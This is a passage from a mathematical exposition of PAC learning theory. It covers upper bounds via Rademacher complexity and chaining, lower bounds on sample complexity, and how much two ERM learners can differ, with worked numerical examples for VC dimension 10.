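To prove it, let M be the maximum of the unnormalised sums Σ σᵢaᵢ, and take any λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)]. The right-hand side is at most the sum of E[e^(λΣσᵢaᵢ)] over all N vectors. The average of e^x and e^(−x) is at most e^(x²/2), so each term in this sum is at most e^(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/r, where it equals r√(2 ln N).

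A labelling of m points with ±1 is a vector of length √m. By the lemma of Sauer and Shelah, N is at most (em/d)^d, so

R_m ≤ √(2d ln(em/d)/m).

The logarithm remains, and solving for m again gives d ln(1/ε)/ε². Bartlett and Mendelson also state a bound in terms of the logarithm of the number of labellings of the sample, but using d to bound that number introduces the same extra logarithmic factor.

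The bound is loose for thresholds. Thresholds can label 100 points in 101 ways, which gives a bound of 0.30, twice the true value of about 0.15. For a million points the bound is 0.0053, more than three times the true value of about 0.0016. The true value shrinks like 1.6/√m, without the bound's logarithmic factor.

### Chaining

Like the union bound, the finite-class lemma treats similar labellings as unrelated. Chaining, which Richard Dudley developed in the 1960s for Gaussian processes, uses the similarity between labellings. It approximates each labelling by coarser and coarser representatives and bounds the error of each approximation separately.

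Define the distance between two labellings as u, where u² is the fraction of sample points on which they disagree. Let N(u) be the largest number of labellings that H can produce on the sample with every two more than u apart. David Haussler proved in 1995 that

N(u) ≤ e(d + 1) · (2e/u²)^d ≤ (2e/u)^(2d).

This packing bound on the number of labellings more than u apart does not depend on m, although a larger sample may allow more labellings in total.

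*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) gives an elementary proof of a slightly weaker bound. Take N labellings, every two of which disagree on more than a fraction η of the points, and draw k points at random. A given pair agrees on all k points with probability at most e^(−ηk). If k is at least 2 ln(N)/η, this probability is at most 1/N². There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so with positive probability the k points distinguish all the labellings. N is then at most the growth function at k, and solving this inequality gives N ≤ (5e/η)^(2d). Since η = u², the exponent of 1/u is twice as large as in Haussler's bound, which increases the bound obtained by chaining by only a constant factor.

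#### Adding up the levels

For each k = 0, 1, 2, …, let V_k be a largest possible set of labellings in which every two are more than 2^(−k) apart. Every labelling is within 2^(−k) of some member of V_k, since otherwise we could add it to the set. V₀ has a single member, because no distance exceeds 1. Once 4^(−k) is below 1/m, V_k contains every labelling of the sample.

Start from any labelling in that finest set, move to the nearest member of the next coarser set, and continue until V₀. The signed sum of the original labelling equals the signed sum of the single member of V₀, which has expectation zero, plus the differences along the chain. A link between V_k and V_(k−1) joins labellings at most 2^(−(k−1)) apart. Their difference is a vector of length at most 4 · 2^(−k) · √m, because it is ±2 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere. The member of V_k determines the link, so there are at most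 N(2^(−k)) different links at level k. Applying the finite-class lemma at each level gives

R_m ≤ (4√2/√m) · Σ 2^(−k) · √(ln N(2^(−k))),

where the sum runs over k ≥ 1. In the running example, Haussler's bound gives the following contributions to √m · R_m:

| Level k | Minimum disagreement between members | Bound on ln N | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of points | 34.2 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 48.1 | 9.8 |
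| 3 | 1.56% | 61.9 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 and above | 0.1% or less | 89.6 or more | 3.6 in total |

Finer levels have more members, but each link is half as long as at the level before. A level's contribution depends on its number of members only through the square root of a logarithm, so the halving outweighs the growth in members and the contributions sum to 38.6, however large the sample is.

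For general d, an integral bounds the sum:

R_m ≤ (8√2/√m) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du ≤ 16 · √(d/m) · ∫ √(ln(2e/u)) du,

with both integrals from 0 to 1/2. The last integrand becomes infinite as u approaches 0, but so slowly that the area under it is finite. Substituting u = e^(−s)/2 turns the integral into

(1/2) · ∫ √(s + ln(4e)) · e^(−s) ds, from s = 0 to infinity,

which is about 0.91. Hence R_m ≤ 15√(d/m) for every class with d ≥ 1.

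By the bound on L(ĥ) above, every ERM learner then has excess error at most 15√(d/m) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/m), with probability at least 1 − δ. For this to be at most ε, it is enough that

m ≥ (450d + 4 ln(2/δ))/ε².

This is the theorem's upper bound for the agnostic case, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

### Who removed the logarithm

Bartlett and Mendelson, whom Daniely and colleagues cite for the theorem, state an error bound with √(d/m) and no logarithm, and present it as an improvement on the 1971 result. The bound in their opening statement is meant to hold with confidence 1 − δ, but as printed it has no term in δ. That term appears in their later bound with Rademacher complexity, which they do prove.

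To reach √(d/m), they combine an inequality by Dudley with Haussler's packing bound and refer to earlier work by Mendelson. They work with Gaussian complexity, which uses normally distributed random numbers instead of random signs and is at least a constant times Rademacher complexity. Their paper gives a convenient proof of the theorem, but the tools that remove the logarithm are older.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* instead credits chaining and Talagrand. In *Sharper Bounds for Gaussian and Empirical Processes*, Talagrand (1994) proved near-optimal bounds on the probability that the largest deviation of an average from its mean, over a class of functions, exceeds M/√m. Applied to the mistakes of the hypotheses in H, this theorem controls the largest gap between sample error and true error. The chain of inequalities at the start of this section then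 gives a guarantee for every ERM learner.

Talagrand's paper appeared a year before Haussler's packing bound. Removing the logarithm does not require Haussler's sharper bound. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) note in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* that chaining with an older covering bound of Dudley's also gives √(d/m), up to a constant.

*The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) is mainly about learning when the distribution changes over time, but it also gives a relatively simple proof of the bound (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² for agnostic learning from a fixed distribution. Talagrand's work came earlier, so he has the better claim to the log-free deviation bound, but Long stated its consequence for learning three years before Bartlett and Mendelson.

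### A better order with a worse number

Zhang studies learners whose prediction at any given point rarely changes when they retrain on fresh data. The construction averages many ERM learners, so it needs an explicit guarantee for each of them. Zhang proves by chaining that every ERM learner covered by the paper's conventions succeeds with

m ≥ 2^16 · (d + ln(2/δ))/ε²

examples. In the running example, this log-free bound requires 10.0 billion examples, about 175 times as many as the 1971 union bound. Other routes give quite different numbers for the same problem:

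| Route to the bound | Logarithm of 1/ε | Examples for d = 10, ε = δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis | yes | 57.1 million |
| Rademacher complexity with the finite-class lemma | yes | 3.97 million |
| Chaining with Haussler's bound, level by level | no | 17.5 million |
| Chaining with the constant of Mathiasen and colleagues | no | 372 million |
| Zhang's formula | no | 10.0 billion |

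The second row improves on the first by a factor of 14 but keeps the logarithm. Most of the gain comes from better exponents in the inequalities. The fourth row uses the bound R_m ≤ 60√(d/m), which Mathiasen and colleagues obtain by tracking the constants in a textbook chaining argument.

Zhang chose 2^16 as a simple constant. With it, the last step of the proof shows that the largest gap is below 0.28ε, although ε/2 would be enough. Solving the final inequality exactly reduces the requirement to about 2.0 billion examples. Most of the remaining excess comes from the weaker packing bound, a looser count of links and a two-sided bound on the gap. None of this affects Zhang's main result, which concerns orders of growth.

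A bound without a logarithm beats one with a logarithm once ε is small enough, but the ε required can be extremely small. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the level-by-level chaining bound beats the finite-class bound only when ε is below about 10^(−15), and Zhang's formula beats the 1971 inequality only when ε is below about 10^(−677). At any practical accuracy, the finite-class bound gives the best guarantee in the table.

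The log-free bound still better describes how the number of examples needed scales with ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies that bound by exactly 100. The finite-class bound rises from 3.97 million to about 512 million, a factor of 129, and the extra 29% comes from the method of proof.

### Why chaining does not remove the logarithm in the realizable case

Every agnostic guarantee also holds in the realizable case, so chaining gives an error of order √(d/m) there too. The earlier proof gives a better bound, (d/m) · ln(m/d). In the running example, the chaining bound requires 17.5 million examples, while the earlier realizable bound requires 29,464. To match the earlier bound, a chaining proof has to use the fact that some hypothesis is perfect.

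It can do so by considering only hypotheses close to the perfect one. A hypothesis with true error near ε disagrees with the perfect hypothesis on about a fraction ε of the sample, so their labellings are about √ε apart. The chain can then start at distance r = √ε instead of 1, and the relevant integral is

∫ √(ln(2e/u)) du, from u = 0 to r.

The integrand is smallest at u = r, so the integral is at least r√(ln(2e/r)). It exceeds this by at most 0.89r. For small ε, it is therefore of order √(ε ln(1/ε)), and the bound on the largest gap among these hypotheses becomes a constant times

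√(d/m) · √(ε ln(1/ε)).

Bringing this below ε takes on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε examples, so the logarithm returns.

The difference comes from the coarsest level of the chain, which contributes most to the sum. In the agnostic case, the labellings at that level are a constant distance apart, and their number is at most exponential in d, regardless of ε. In the realizable case, the chain starts at distance √ε, where the packing bound allows about (1/ε)^d labellings. Some classes have far fewer well-separated labellings near the perfect hypothesis, and the same method gives a bound without the logarithm for those classes.

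One formula covers both cases. Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001), in *Improved Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Learning*, measure the gap between sample error and true error relative to the size of the errors. They require it to be at most α times the sum of the two errors and a small constant ν. The number of examples that achieves this for all hypotheses at once is of order

(d ln(1/ν) + ln(1/δ))/(α²ν).

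This formula gives the agnostic bound when ν is constant and α is proportional to ε, because ln(1/ν) is then a constant. When α is constant and ν is proportional to ε, it gives the realizable bound, with its factor of ln(1/ε). Li and colleagues also show that the formula is within a constant factor of the best possible, so a sharper proof of this kind of uniform estimate cannot remove the logarithm for every class.

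## Lower bounds for every learner, and how far apart two ERM learners can be

The upper bounds limit how badly any ERM learner can do. To compare two ERM learners, we also need a limit on how well the best one can do. A lower bound on m_PAC gives such a limit for all learners, ERM or not. The proofs construct distributions for which a small sample doesn't determine the labels, so any learner has to guess.

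### Labels that the sample does not show

Suppose that H shatters a set of 2m points, that D is uniform on them, and that a fair coin flip decides the true label of each point independently. Some hypothesis in H matches these labels because H shatters the set, so the problem is realizable. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the points unseen, and their labels are independent of the sample. Any learner's output therefore mislabels each unseen point with probability 1/2, so its average error is at least 1/4.

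This is an average over all labellings, so at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8 under that labelling. The error is at most 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, and p is therefore at least 1/7. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, uses this argument to show that no learner can learn a class of infinite VC dimension. Such a class shatters a set of 2m points for every m, so no sample size meets the guarantee for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ < 1/7. The hard distribution may change with m, so there need not be a single distribution on which the learner fails at every sample size.

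For finite d, the argument shows only that a learner needs more than d/2 examples, however small ε is. Blumer and colleagues proved a similar bound, which is 10 in the running example (d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01). Under a uniform distribution, the learner sees new points too quickly.

In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989) slow the learner down by making most of the points rare. They take d shattered points, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Most examples then repeat the common point and give no information about the rare ones.

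Suppose the sample contains at most half of the rare points. The learner has to guess the labels of the rest, so on average it mislabels at least a quarter of the rare points, and its expected error is at least 2ε. If we assume in the learner's favour that it labels the common point correctly, its error is at most 8ε, even if it mislabels every rare point. By the same reasoning as before, its error exceeds ε with probability more than 1/7.

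It remains to check how often a sample contains so few rare points. With m = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, the expected number of draws from the rare points is 8εm = (d − 1)/4. Seeing more than half of the rare points would take over twice that many draws, and a standard tail bound limits the probability of this to e^(−(d−1)/12), which is at most 0.921 for d ≥ 2. With probability at least 0.079, then, the learner sees at most half of the rare points, and it then fails with probability more than 1/7. The product is above 0.011, so for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs more than

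(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples. The proof places no restriction on the learner, which may use unlimited computing time, make random choices and output functions outside H.

In the running example this bound is only 29 examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to optimise the constant. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) improved the bound to (d − 1)/(12ε), or 75 examples, by adjusting the rare points' probabilities to the sample size. If each rare point has probability 1/m, a sample of size m misses it with probability about 1/e, where e is the base of the natural logarithm. The learner then guesses wrongly half the time, so the expected error is about (d − 1)/(2em). Bringing the expected error down to 0.01 would take about 166 examples.

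### The price of confidence

The bound with ln(1/δ) needs only two hypotheses and two points. Blumer and colleagues take hypotheses that agree at a point a and disagree at a point b. They give b probability ε and a the rest, and then move a tiny amount of probability from a to b so that a mistake at b costs more than ε. With probability close to (1 − ε)^m, every example in the sample is a. Both hypotheses then fit, and whichever label the learner gives to b is wrong if the other hypothesis is the true one. A learner that makes no random choices therefore fails on one of the two with probability above δ unless m is at least

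((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ),

which is 456 in the running example. Choosing the label of b at random halves the failure probability, so for randomised learners ln(1/(2δ)) replaces ln(1/δ).

The construction needs two hypotheses that agree at some point and disagree at another. Any class with at least three hypotheses contains such a pair. If h₁ and h₂ are exact complements, meaning they disagree at every point, a third hypothesis equals neither, so it agrees with h₁ at some points and disagrees with it at others. Hanneke notes that a class of two hypotheses also needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε examples, unless they are exact complements.

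For ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, the two bounds together imply that every learner needs at least (d + ln(1/δ))/(34ε) examples. This is the theorem's lower bound in the realizable case, with C₁ = 1/34. It holds even when d = 1, where the bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues is zero, because δ ≤ 1/100 makes ln(1/δ) at least 4.6, which is more than enough to cover the d term.

Combining the two constructions gives a larger lower bound for the running example. Suppose there are ten shattered points, and nine rare ones each have probability just above 0.01, so that a single wrong guess makes the error too large. After 607 examples, the probability that the sample has missed a given rare point is 0.99^607, or about 0.0022. Multiplying by the nine points and by the 1/2 probability of a wrong guess gives a failure probability of about 0.0101. Allowing for samples that miss several points lowers this to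 0.01004, which still exceeds δ, so every learner needs at least 608 examples.

### Labels that the sample shows only through noise

In the agnostic case, a learner can see a point many times and still not know which label to give it. Suppose each of d shattered points has probability 1/d, and its label is 1 with probability either (1 + β)/2 or (1 − β)/2, but the learner does not know which. The best labelling gives every point its more likely label, and some hypothesis in H does this because H shatters the set. Each point where the learner chooses the other label adds β/d to its excess error.

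A sample of m examples contains about m/d flips of each coin. The majority of those flips typically matches the coin's more likely side only if β is well above √(d/m), because chance alone shifts the frequency of heads by about that much. Mistakes are rare when β is large and add little error when β is small, so the expected excess error is largest at an intermediate value of β, about 0.75√(d/m). The majority is then wrong at about 23% of the points, and the expected excess error is about 0.17√(d/m). Reducing this error to ε takes about d/(35ε²) examples.

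Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, prove a lower bound on the worst-case expected excess error of any learner. When m is much larger than d, the bound is 0.16997√(d/m), the sharpest that holds for every class of VC dimension d. They also derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed at a given confidence level. When ε is small and δ is below 1/64, a learner needs more than d/(41.3ε²) examples, compared with d/(320ε²) in the best earlier result. In the running example, this raises the lower bound from 313 examples to 2,422.

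Kontorovich and Pinelis also correct the lower bound in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. The book gives 8d/ε², which would be 800,000 examples here, but its proof contains a calculation error. With the error fixed, the proof yields d/(512ε²), or 196 examples. The book's constant was 4,096 times too large, though the order of growth is unaffected.

A single biased coin is enough to prove the confidence term in the lower bound. Suppose all the probability is on one point where two hypotheses disagree, and its label is 1 with probability either (1 + η)/2 or (1 − η)/2, where η is slightly larger than ε. The wrong hypothesis then has an error more than ε above that of the right one, so the learner has to work out the coin's bias from its sample. *Neural Network Learning* builds its general lower bound on the same problem of identifying a coin's bias.

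Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities of a particular sequence of m labels under the two coins. For each sequence the learner has to choose one coin, and it is wrong if the other produced the labels. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least the sum of min(P₊, P₋) over all sequences. An inequality of Lucien Le Cam, which Devroye and Lugosi use in their proofs, bounds this below by half the square of the sum of √(P₊P₋). Each flip multiplies the latter sum by √(1 − η²), so the larger of the two failure probabilities is at least

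(1/4) · (1 − η²)^m.

For this to be at most δ, m must be at least about ln(1/(4δ))/ε², which is about 32,200 in the running example. The best possible rule for this problem is to follow the majority, and calculating its failure probability directly raises the minimum to about 54,100 examples.

Two hypotheses that are exact complements are easy to learn in the realizable case but not in the agnostic case, because they disagree at the point in question and the coin is equally hard to identify. Aigner-Horev and colleagues still assume at least three hypotheses for both lower bounds, which lets them state a single condition. For ε ≤ 1/24 and δ ≤ 1/100, the coin bound and the bound of Kontorovich and Pinelis together give the theorem's agnostic lower bound with C₁ = 1/43.

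These are the lower bounds for the running example:

| Case | Source of the bound | Examples that every learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Uniform distribution on the shattered points | 10 |
| Realizable | Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, (d − 1)/(32ε) | 29 |
| Realizable | Devroye and Lugosi, (d − 1)/(12ε) | 75 |
| Realizable | Two hypotheses that differ at a rare point | 456 |
| Realizable | Nine rare points of probability just above ε | 608 |
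| Agnostic | Earlier bound, d/(320ε²) | 313 |
| Agnostic | Kontorovich and Pinelis, d/(41.3ε²) | 2,422 |
| Agnostic | One coin, exact calculation | about 54,100 |

In the agnostic case with d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the largest lower bound on the number of examples comes from the confidence requirement and does not depend on d. For large d, the dimension-based bound proved by Kontorovich and Pinelis is larger, because it grows in proportion to d.

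### When the best hypothesis has a small error

The agnostic lower bounds use labels that are almost fair coin flips, so even the best hypothesis has an error near 1/2. If we know that L* is small, a learner needs fewer examples. Devroye and Lugosi prove a lower bound for this case by placing d − 1 noisy points in a region of total probability about 2L* and putting the remaining probability on one point without noise. The noisy labels are still nearly fair coin flips, so the best hypothesis errs on about half of the noisy region, which gives it the required error L*.

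An excess error of ε overall corresponds to an excess of ε/(2L*) within the noisy region. Learning to that accuracy takes on the order of d(2L*/ε)² examples from the region. Only a fraction 2L* of the sample falls there, so the total is of order

L*d/ε².

A separate argument by Devroye and Lugosi shows that, for ε ≤ L* ≤ 1/4, every learner also needs (L*/(4ε²)) · ln(1/(4δ)) examples. Mathiasen and colleagues combine bounds of this kind with the realizable ones. Up to a constant, the resulting requirement is

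(d + ln(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε).

When L* is below ε, the second term dominates and the requirement is the same as in the realizable case. When L* is a constant such as 1/4, the first term gives the usual agnostic rate. At L* = 1/2, no examples are needed, because random guessing already has error 1/2.

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) finds a gap between such a lower bound and the guarantee for ERM. Expressed as a number of examples, the ERM guarantee, as Mathiasen and colleagues describe it, has an extra factor of ln(1/L*) on d in the first term. This factor is 1.4 for L* = 1/4 and 6.9 for L* = 0.001. In the second term, d has an extra logarithmic factor of the same kind as in the realizable case. The agnostic theorem has no logarithm because its worst case is a distribution with large L*. If L* is known to be small, the proved range for ERM learners includes a logarithm again.

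### The ratio between two ERM learners

For two ERM learners A and B for the same class, m_A/m_B is at most m_ERM/m_PAC. In the realizable case, the theorem as Daniely and colleagues state it therefore gives

m_A/m_B ≤ (C₂/C₁) · (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (d + ln(1/δ)).

The factor 1/ε cancels. The second fraction is a weighted average of ln(1/ε) and 1, with weights d and ln(1/δ), so for ε below 1/e it lies between 1 and ln(1/ε). In the agnostic case only C₂/C₁ remains.

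In the running example, the weighted average is 50.7/14.6, or about 3.5. It falls to 2.5 for δ = 10^(−6), to 1.6 for δ = 10^(−20) and to 1.15 for δ = 10^(−100). The dimension matters less as δ shrinks, because every learner then needs most of its examples to guard against an unrepresentative sample. But for practical values of δ and large d, the average is close to ln(1/ε). With d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, it is 4.59, compared with ln(1/ε) = 4.61.

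Even when this average tends to 1, the bound on m_A/m_B only approaches C₂/C₁. For a finite class H, the union bound over hypotheses shows that every consistent learner succeeds with (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(−ln(1 − ε)) examples, and the argument with two hypotheses shows that every learner needs about ln(1/(2δ))/(−ln(1 − ε)). The ratio of these two numbers tends to 1 as δ shrinks with H and ε fixed, so m_A/m_B also tends to 1 for any two consistent learners.

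Kontorovich and Pinelis find a similar agreement in the agnostic case for one particular class, the class of all labellings of d points. An ERM learner for this class must predict the majority label in the sample at each point. ERM learners can therefore differ only at points where the labels are tied, including points absent from the sample. The worst-case expected excess error of any ERM learner is of order √(d/m) and is within a constant times d/m of the best learner's. When m/d is large, the tie-breaking rule therefore has a negligible effect on this error.

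### The constants outweigh the logarithm

In the realizable case, the values C₁ = 1/34 and C₂ = 12 work for ε ≤ 1/12 and δ ≤ 1/100, so C₂/C₁ = 408. In the running example, the general inequality therefore allows one consistent learner to need about 1,400 times as many examples as another. The constants are worse in the agnostic case, where C₁ = 1/43 and the chaining bound of the previous section gives C₂ = 450, so C₂/C₁ = 19,350.

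Using the best available bound on each side gives much smaller ratios:

| | Every learner needs at least | Every ERM learner succeeds with | Proved ratio | Ratio without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | 608 | 29,464 | 48 | 3.5 |
| Agnostic | about 54,100 | 3.97 million | 73 | 1 |

The realizable ratio of 48 (65 with the standard lower bound of 456) is roughly the product of 3.5 from the logarithm and 14 from constants. The logarithm ln(1/ε) alone would reach 14 only if ε were below one in a million. The proved ratio is larger in the agnostic case, even though the theorem has no logarithm there. So at ordinary accuracies, whether a bound contains a logarithm is a poor guide to how tightly the theory constrains the choice of ERM learner.

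Much of this uncertainty may come from the proofs rather than from differences between learners. For the class of all 1,024 labellings of ten points, the union bound over hypotheses guarantees that 1,154 examples are enough in the realizable case. The lower bound of 608 also applies to this class, so no consistent learner for it needs twice as many examples as another. For half-spaces in nine dimensions, which have the same VC dimension, the upper and lower bounds given so far differ by a factor of 48.

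The theorem implies that, in the realizable case, no ERM learner can have a sample complexity that grows like d² or like 1/ε², because either would eventually exceed the upper bound that all ERM learners share. Someone with a constant multiple of d ln(1/ε)/ε examples, plus the usual extra examples for confidence, can therefore choose an ERM learner for its speed or simplicity and keep the guarantee.

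The theorem does not show which of two ERM learners is better, and neither does a comparison of their upper bounds. The smallest-box learner's guarantee of 6,908 examples is far below the general bound of 29,464, but the difference could come from a real advantage or only from a more careful proof. To show that another consistent learner needs more examples, one must find a distribution on which it still fails when given more than 6,908.

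## Two ERM learners that differ by the logarithm

Such a distribution is easier to find for a simpler class than boxes. In the class of all sets with at most one point, two ERM learners can differ only in when they return the empty set, yet one needs more examples than the other by a factor that grows like ln(1/ε).

### The position of the empty set

In this section, a set stands for the hypothesis that labels its members 1 and everything else 0. The target is the hypothesis with true error zero. The instances are numbered 1 to 99, and H consists of the 99 one-point sets and the empty set. H has VC dimension 1, because no hypothesis in it labels two points 1.

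Two ERM learners each return the first hypothesis that fits the sample, but they search in different fixed orders. The empty-first learner uses the order ∅, {1}, {2}, …, {99}. The empty-last learner uses {1}, {2}, …, {99}, ∅. If the sample contains a point with label 1, only one hypothesis fits, and both learners return it. If all labels are 0, the empty-first learner returns the empty set, while the empty-last learner returns the singleton containing the lowest-numbered point missing from the sample.

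Let ε = 0.01, let D be uniform on the 99 points, and let the target be the empty set. The empty-first learner has zero error on every sample. The empty-last learner returns a set containing only one point, which is missing from the sample. That point has probability 1/99, so the learner's error stays just above ε until the sample contains all 99 points.

The number of draws this takes is known as the coupon-collector problem. When i points are missing, the next new one takes 99/i draws on average, so the whole set takes

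99 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/99) ≈ 513

draws. Most of them go on the last few points. The first 50 points take about 69 draws, the last ten take about 290, and the very last one takes 99.

For δ = 0.1, the empty-last learner needs 675 examples on this distribution. This is close to the worst case for consistent learners of H, because a union bound over the 99 one-point sets shows that 687 examples are enough for all of them. The union bound is nearly tight here because different points are absent from the sample almost independently.

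The empty-first learner needs far fewer examples, whatever the distribution. It makes a mistake only if the target is a one-point set {x} and x is missing from the sample. Its error exceeds ε only if x also has probability above ε, and the sample misses such an x with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). So ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, solving (1 − ε)^m ≤ δ directly gives 230 examples. By the two-hypothesis argument of the previous section, no deterministic learner can succeed with fewer.

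The empty-last learner does better on some distributions. If the target is {1}, it returns {1} on every sample, while the empty-first learner returns {1} only if the sample contains point 1.

The gap widens as ε shrinks, if the number of points grows so that each still has probability just above ε. For δ = 0.1:

| ε | Points | Empty-last learner | Empty-first learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
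| 0.1 | 9 | 38 | 22 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 675 | 230 | 2.9 |
| 0.001 | 999 | about 9,140 | 2,302 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | about 114,600 | 23,025 | 5.0 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | about 16.1 million | about 2.3 million | 7.0 |

For small ε, the empty-last learner needs about (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, so the ratio is about 1 + ln(1/ε)/ln(1/δ). This ratio falls to 1.3 when ε = 0.01 and δ is one in a million.

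The class can stay the same for every ε. On the infinite domain 1, 2, 3, …, a learner can return the lowest-numbered point missing from the sample whenever all labels are 0. For every ε, this learner fails in the same way on the uniform distribution over the first N points, with N just below 1/ε. More familiar classes, such as intervals on a line, have the same weakness. They include the empty interval and a tiny interval around any single point, so an ERM learner can also keep returning tiny intervals around points it has not seen.

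### Sets of at most d points

Auer and Ortner (2007), in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, proved that the logarithm can multiply the VC dimension as well. Their class contains all sets of at most d points and has VC dimension d. The bad learner returns a largest set that fits the sample, and the target is again the empty set. They use d/ε equally likely points, so any d of them have total probability exactly ε. If there is one point fewer, that total is just above ε, and the learner has error above ε whenever at least d points are missing from the sample.

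In the running example (d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01), there are 999 points and the learner has to see 990 of them, which takes 4,651 draws on average. *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm* (Simon, 2015) gives a short proof, based on the coupon-collector problem, that the average number of draws for d/ε points is at least (d/ε)(ln(1/ε) − 1) and that the actual number seldom falls far below it. To succeed with probability 0.99, the learner needs about 5,500 examples.

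The good learner returns the smallest set that fits, which consists of the sample points with label 1. It fails only if the sample misses a part of the target with total probability above ε. The target has at most 2^d subsets, so the union bound gives

m ≥ (d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε,

or 1,154 examples. The bad learner therefore needs nearly five times as many as the good one, and ln(1/ε) is 4.6. Since every learner needs at least 608, the good learner is within a factor of two of the best possible.

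*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) cites Auer and Ortner when it calls the logarithmic factor for ERM in the realizable case unavoidable. The factor is unavoidable in a guarantee that has to cover every class and every ERM learner. But some ERM learners, such as the smallest-set rule, don't need it, and for some classes, such as thresholds, every consistent learner can do without it.

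### Without the empty set

The empty-first learner depends on H containing the empty set. If H contains only the 100 one-point subsets of a 100-point domain, its VC dimension is still 1, but a proper learner has to label some point 1.

Choose a point z at random, let the target be {z}, and let D be uniform on the other 99 points. The sample never contains z, and all its labels are 0. If k of the 99 ordinary points are missing from the sample, the learner faces k + 1 missing points and has no information about which of them is z. A proper learner picks z with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Any other choice gives an error of at least 1/99, which is above ε. Averaged over z, every proper learner therefore fails with probability at least

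E[k/(k + 1)],

where the expectation is over the sample. If even one ordinary point is missing, the learner fails at least half the time, so it too has to collect nearly all the points. For δ = 0.1, this requires at least 605 examples. The bound covers every ERM learner, as well as proper learners that make random choices or don't fit the sample.

An improper learner can return the empty set whenever all labels are 0. On this distribution its error is zero, because z has probability zero. On any other distribution, the earlier analysis of the empty-first learner applies, so 230 examples are enough.

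The two classes have the same VC dimension and the same number of hypotheses, but the logarithm separates different learners in each. The table gives the examples needed for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 by learners without random choices:

| Class | Worst ERM learner | Best ERM learner | Best learner of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 one-point sets and the empty set | 675 to 687 | 230 | 230 |
| 100 one-point sets | 675 to 687 | 605 to 687 | 230 |

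When H contains the empty set, the right tie-breaking rule removes the whole loss. When the empty set is not in H, the worst ERM learner needs at most 14% more examples than the best, and every ERM learner needs more than twice as many as the improper learner. A large ratio m_ERM/m_PAC is therefore not evidence that ERM learners differ much from one another.

The same separation occurs for larger d. Let H contain all sets of exactly d points, choose the target at random, and let D be uniform on about d/(4ε) points outside it. While at least d of these ordinary points are missing from the sample, a proper learner must choose d points and gets at least d/2 of them wrong on average. Its average error is then at least 2ε, and missing points can contribute at most 4ε, so its error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/3. It takes about (d/(4ε)) · ln(1/(4ε)) draws before fewer than d points are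 missing.

In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) state that for every d there are classes of VC dimension d on which all proper learners need on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. They describe this result as folklore that several people derived independently from an argument by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz about problems with many labels. The obstacle in the one-point example is that H contains every labelling with exactly one point labelled 1, but not the labelling that is 0 everywhere. Bousquet and colleagues generalise this pattern into a condition on classes.

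### The Closure algorithm

The smallest-set rule works for many other classes. A class is intersection-closed if the intersection of any two of its sets is also in the class. Axis-parallel boxes, sets of at most d points, and conjunctions (rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have given values) all have this property. The class of one-point sets lacks it unless the empty set is included, because two different one-point sets have an empty intersection.

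For an intersection-closed class, the Closure algorithm returns the intersection of all hypotheses that contain every sample point labelled 1. For boxes, this is the smallest-box learner from earlier. The target is one of the intersected sets, so the output always lies inside it. Closure therefore never labels a point 1 when its true label is 0, and it can ignore the examples labelled 0.

In some infinite classes, the intersection of infinitely many hypotheses can fall outside H. For instance, infinitely many open intervals can intersect in a closed one. Closure is an ERM learner for the class obtained by adding all such intersections to H, and Auer and Ortner show that this larger class has the same VC dimension as H.

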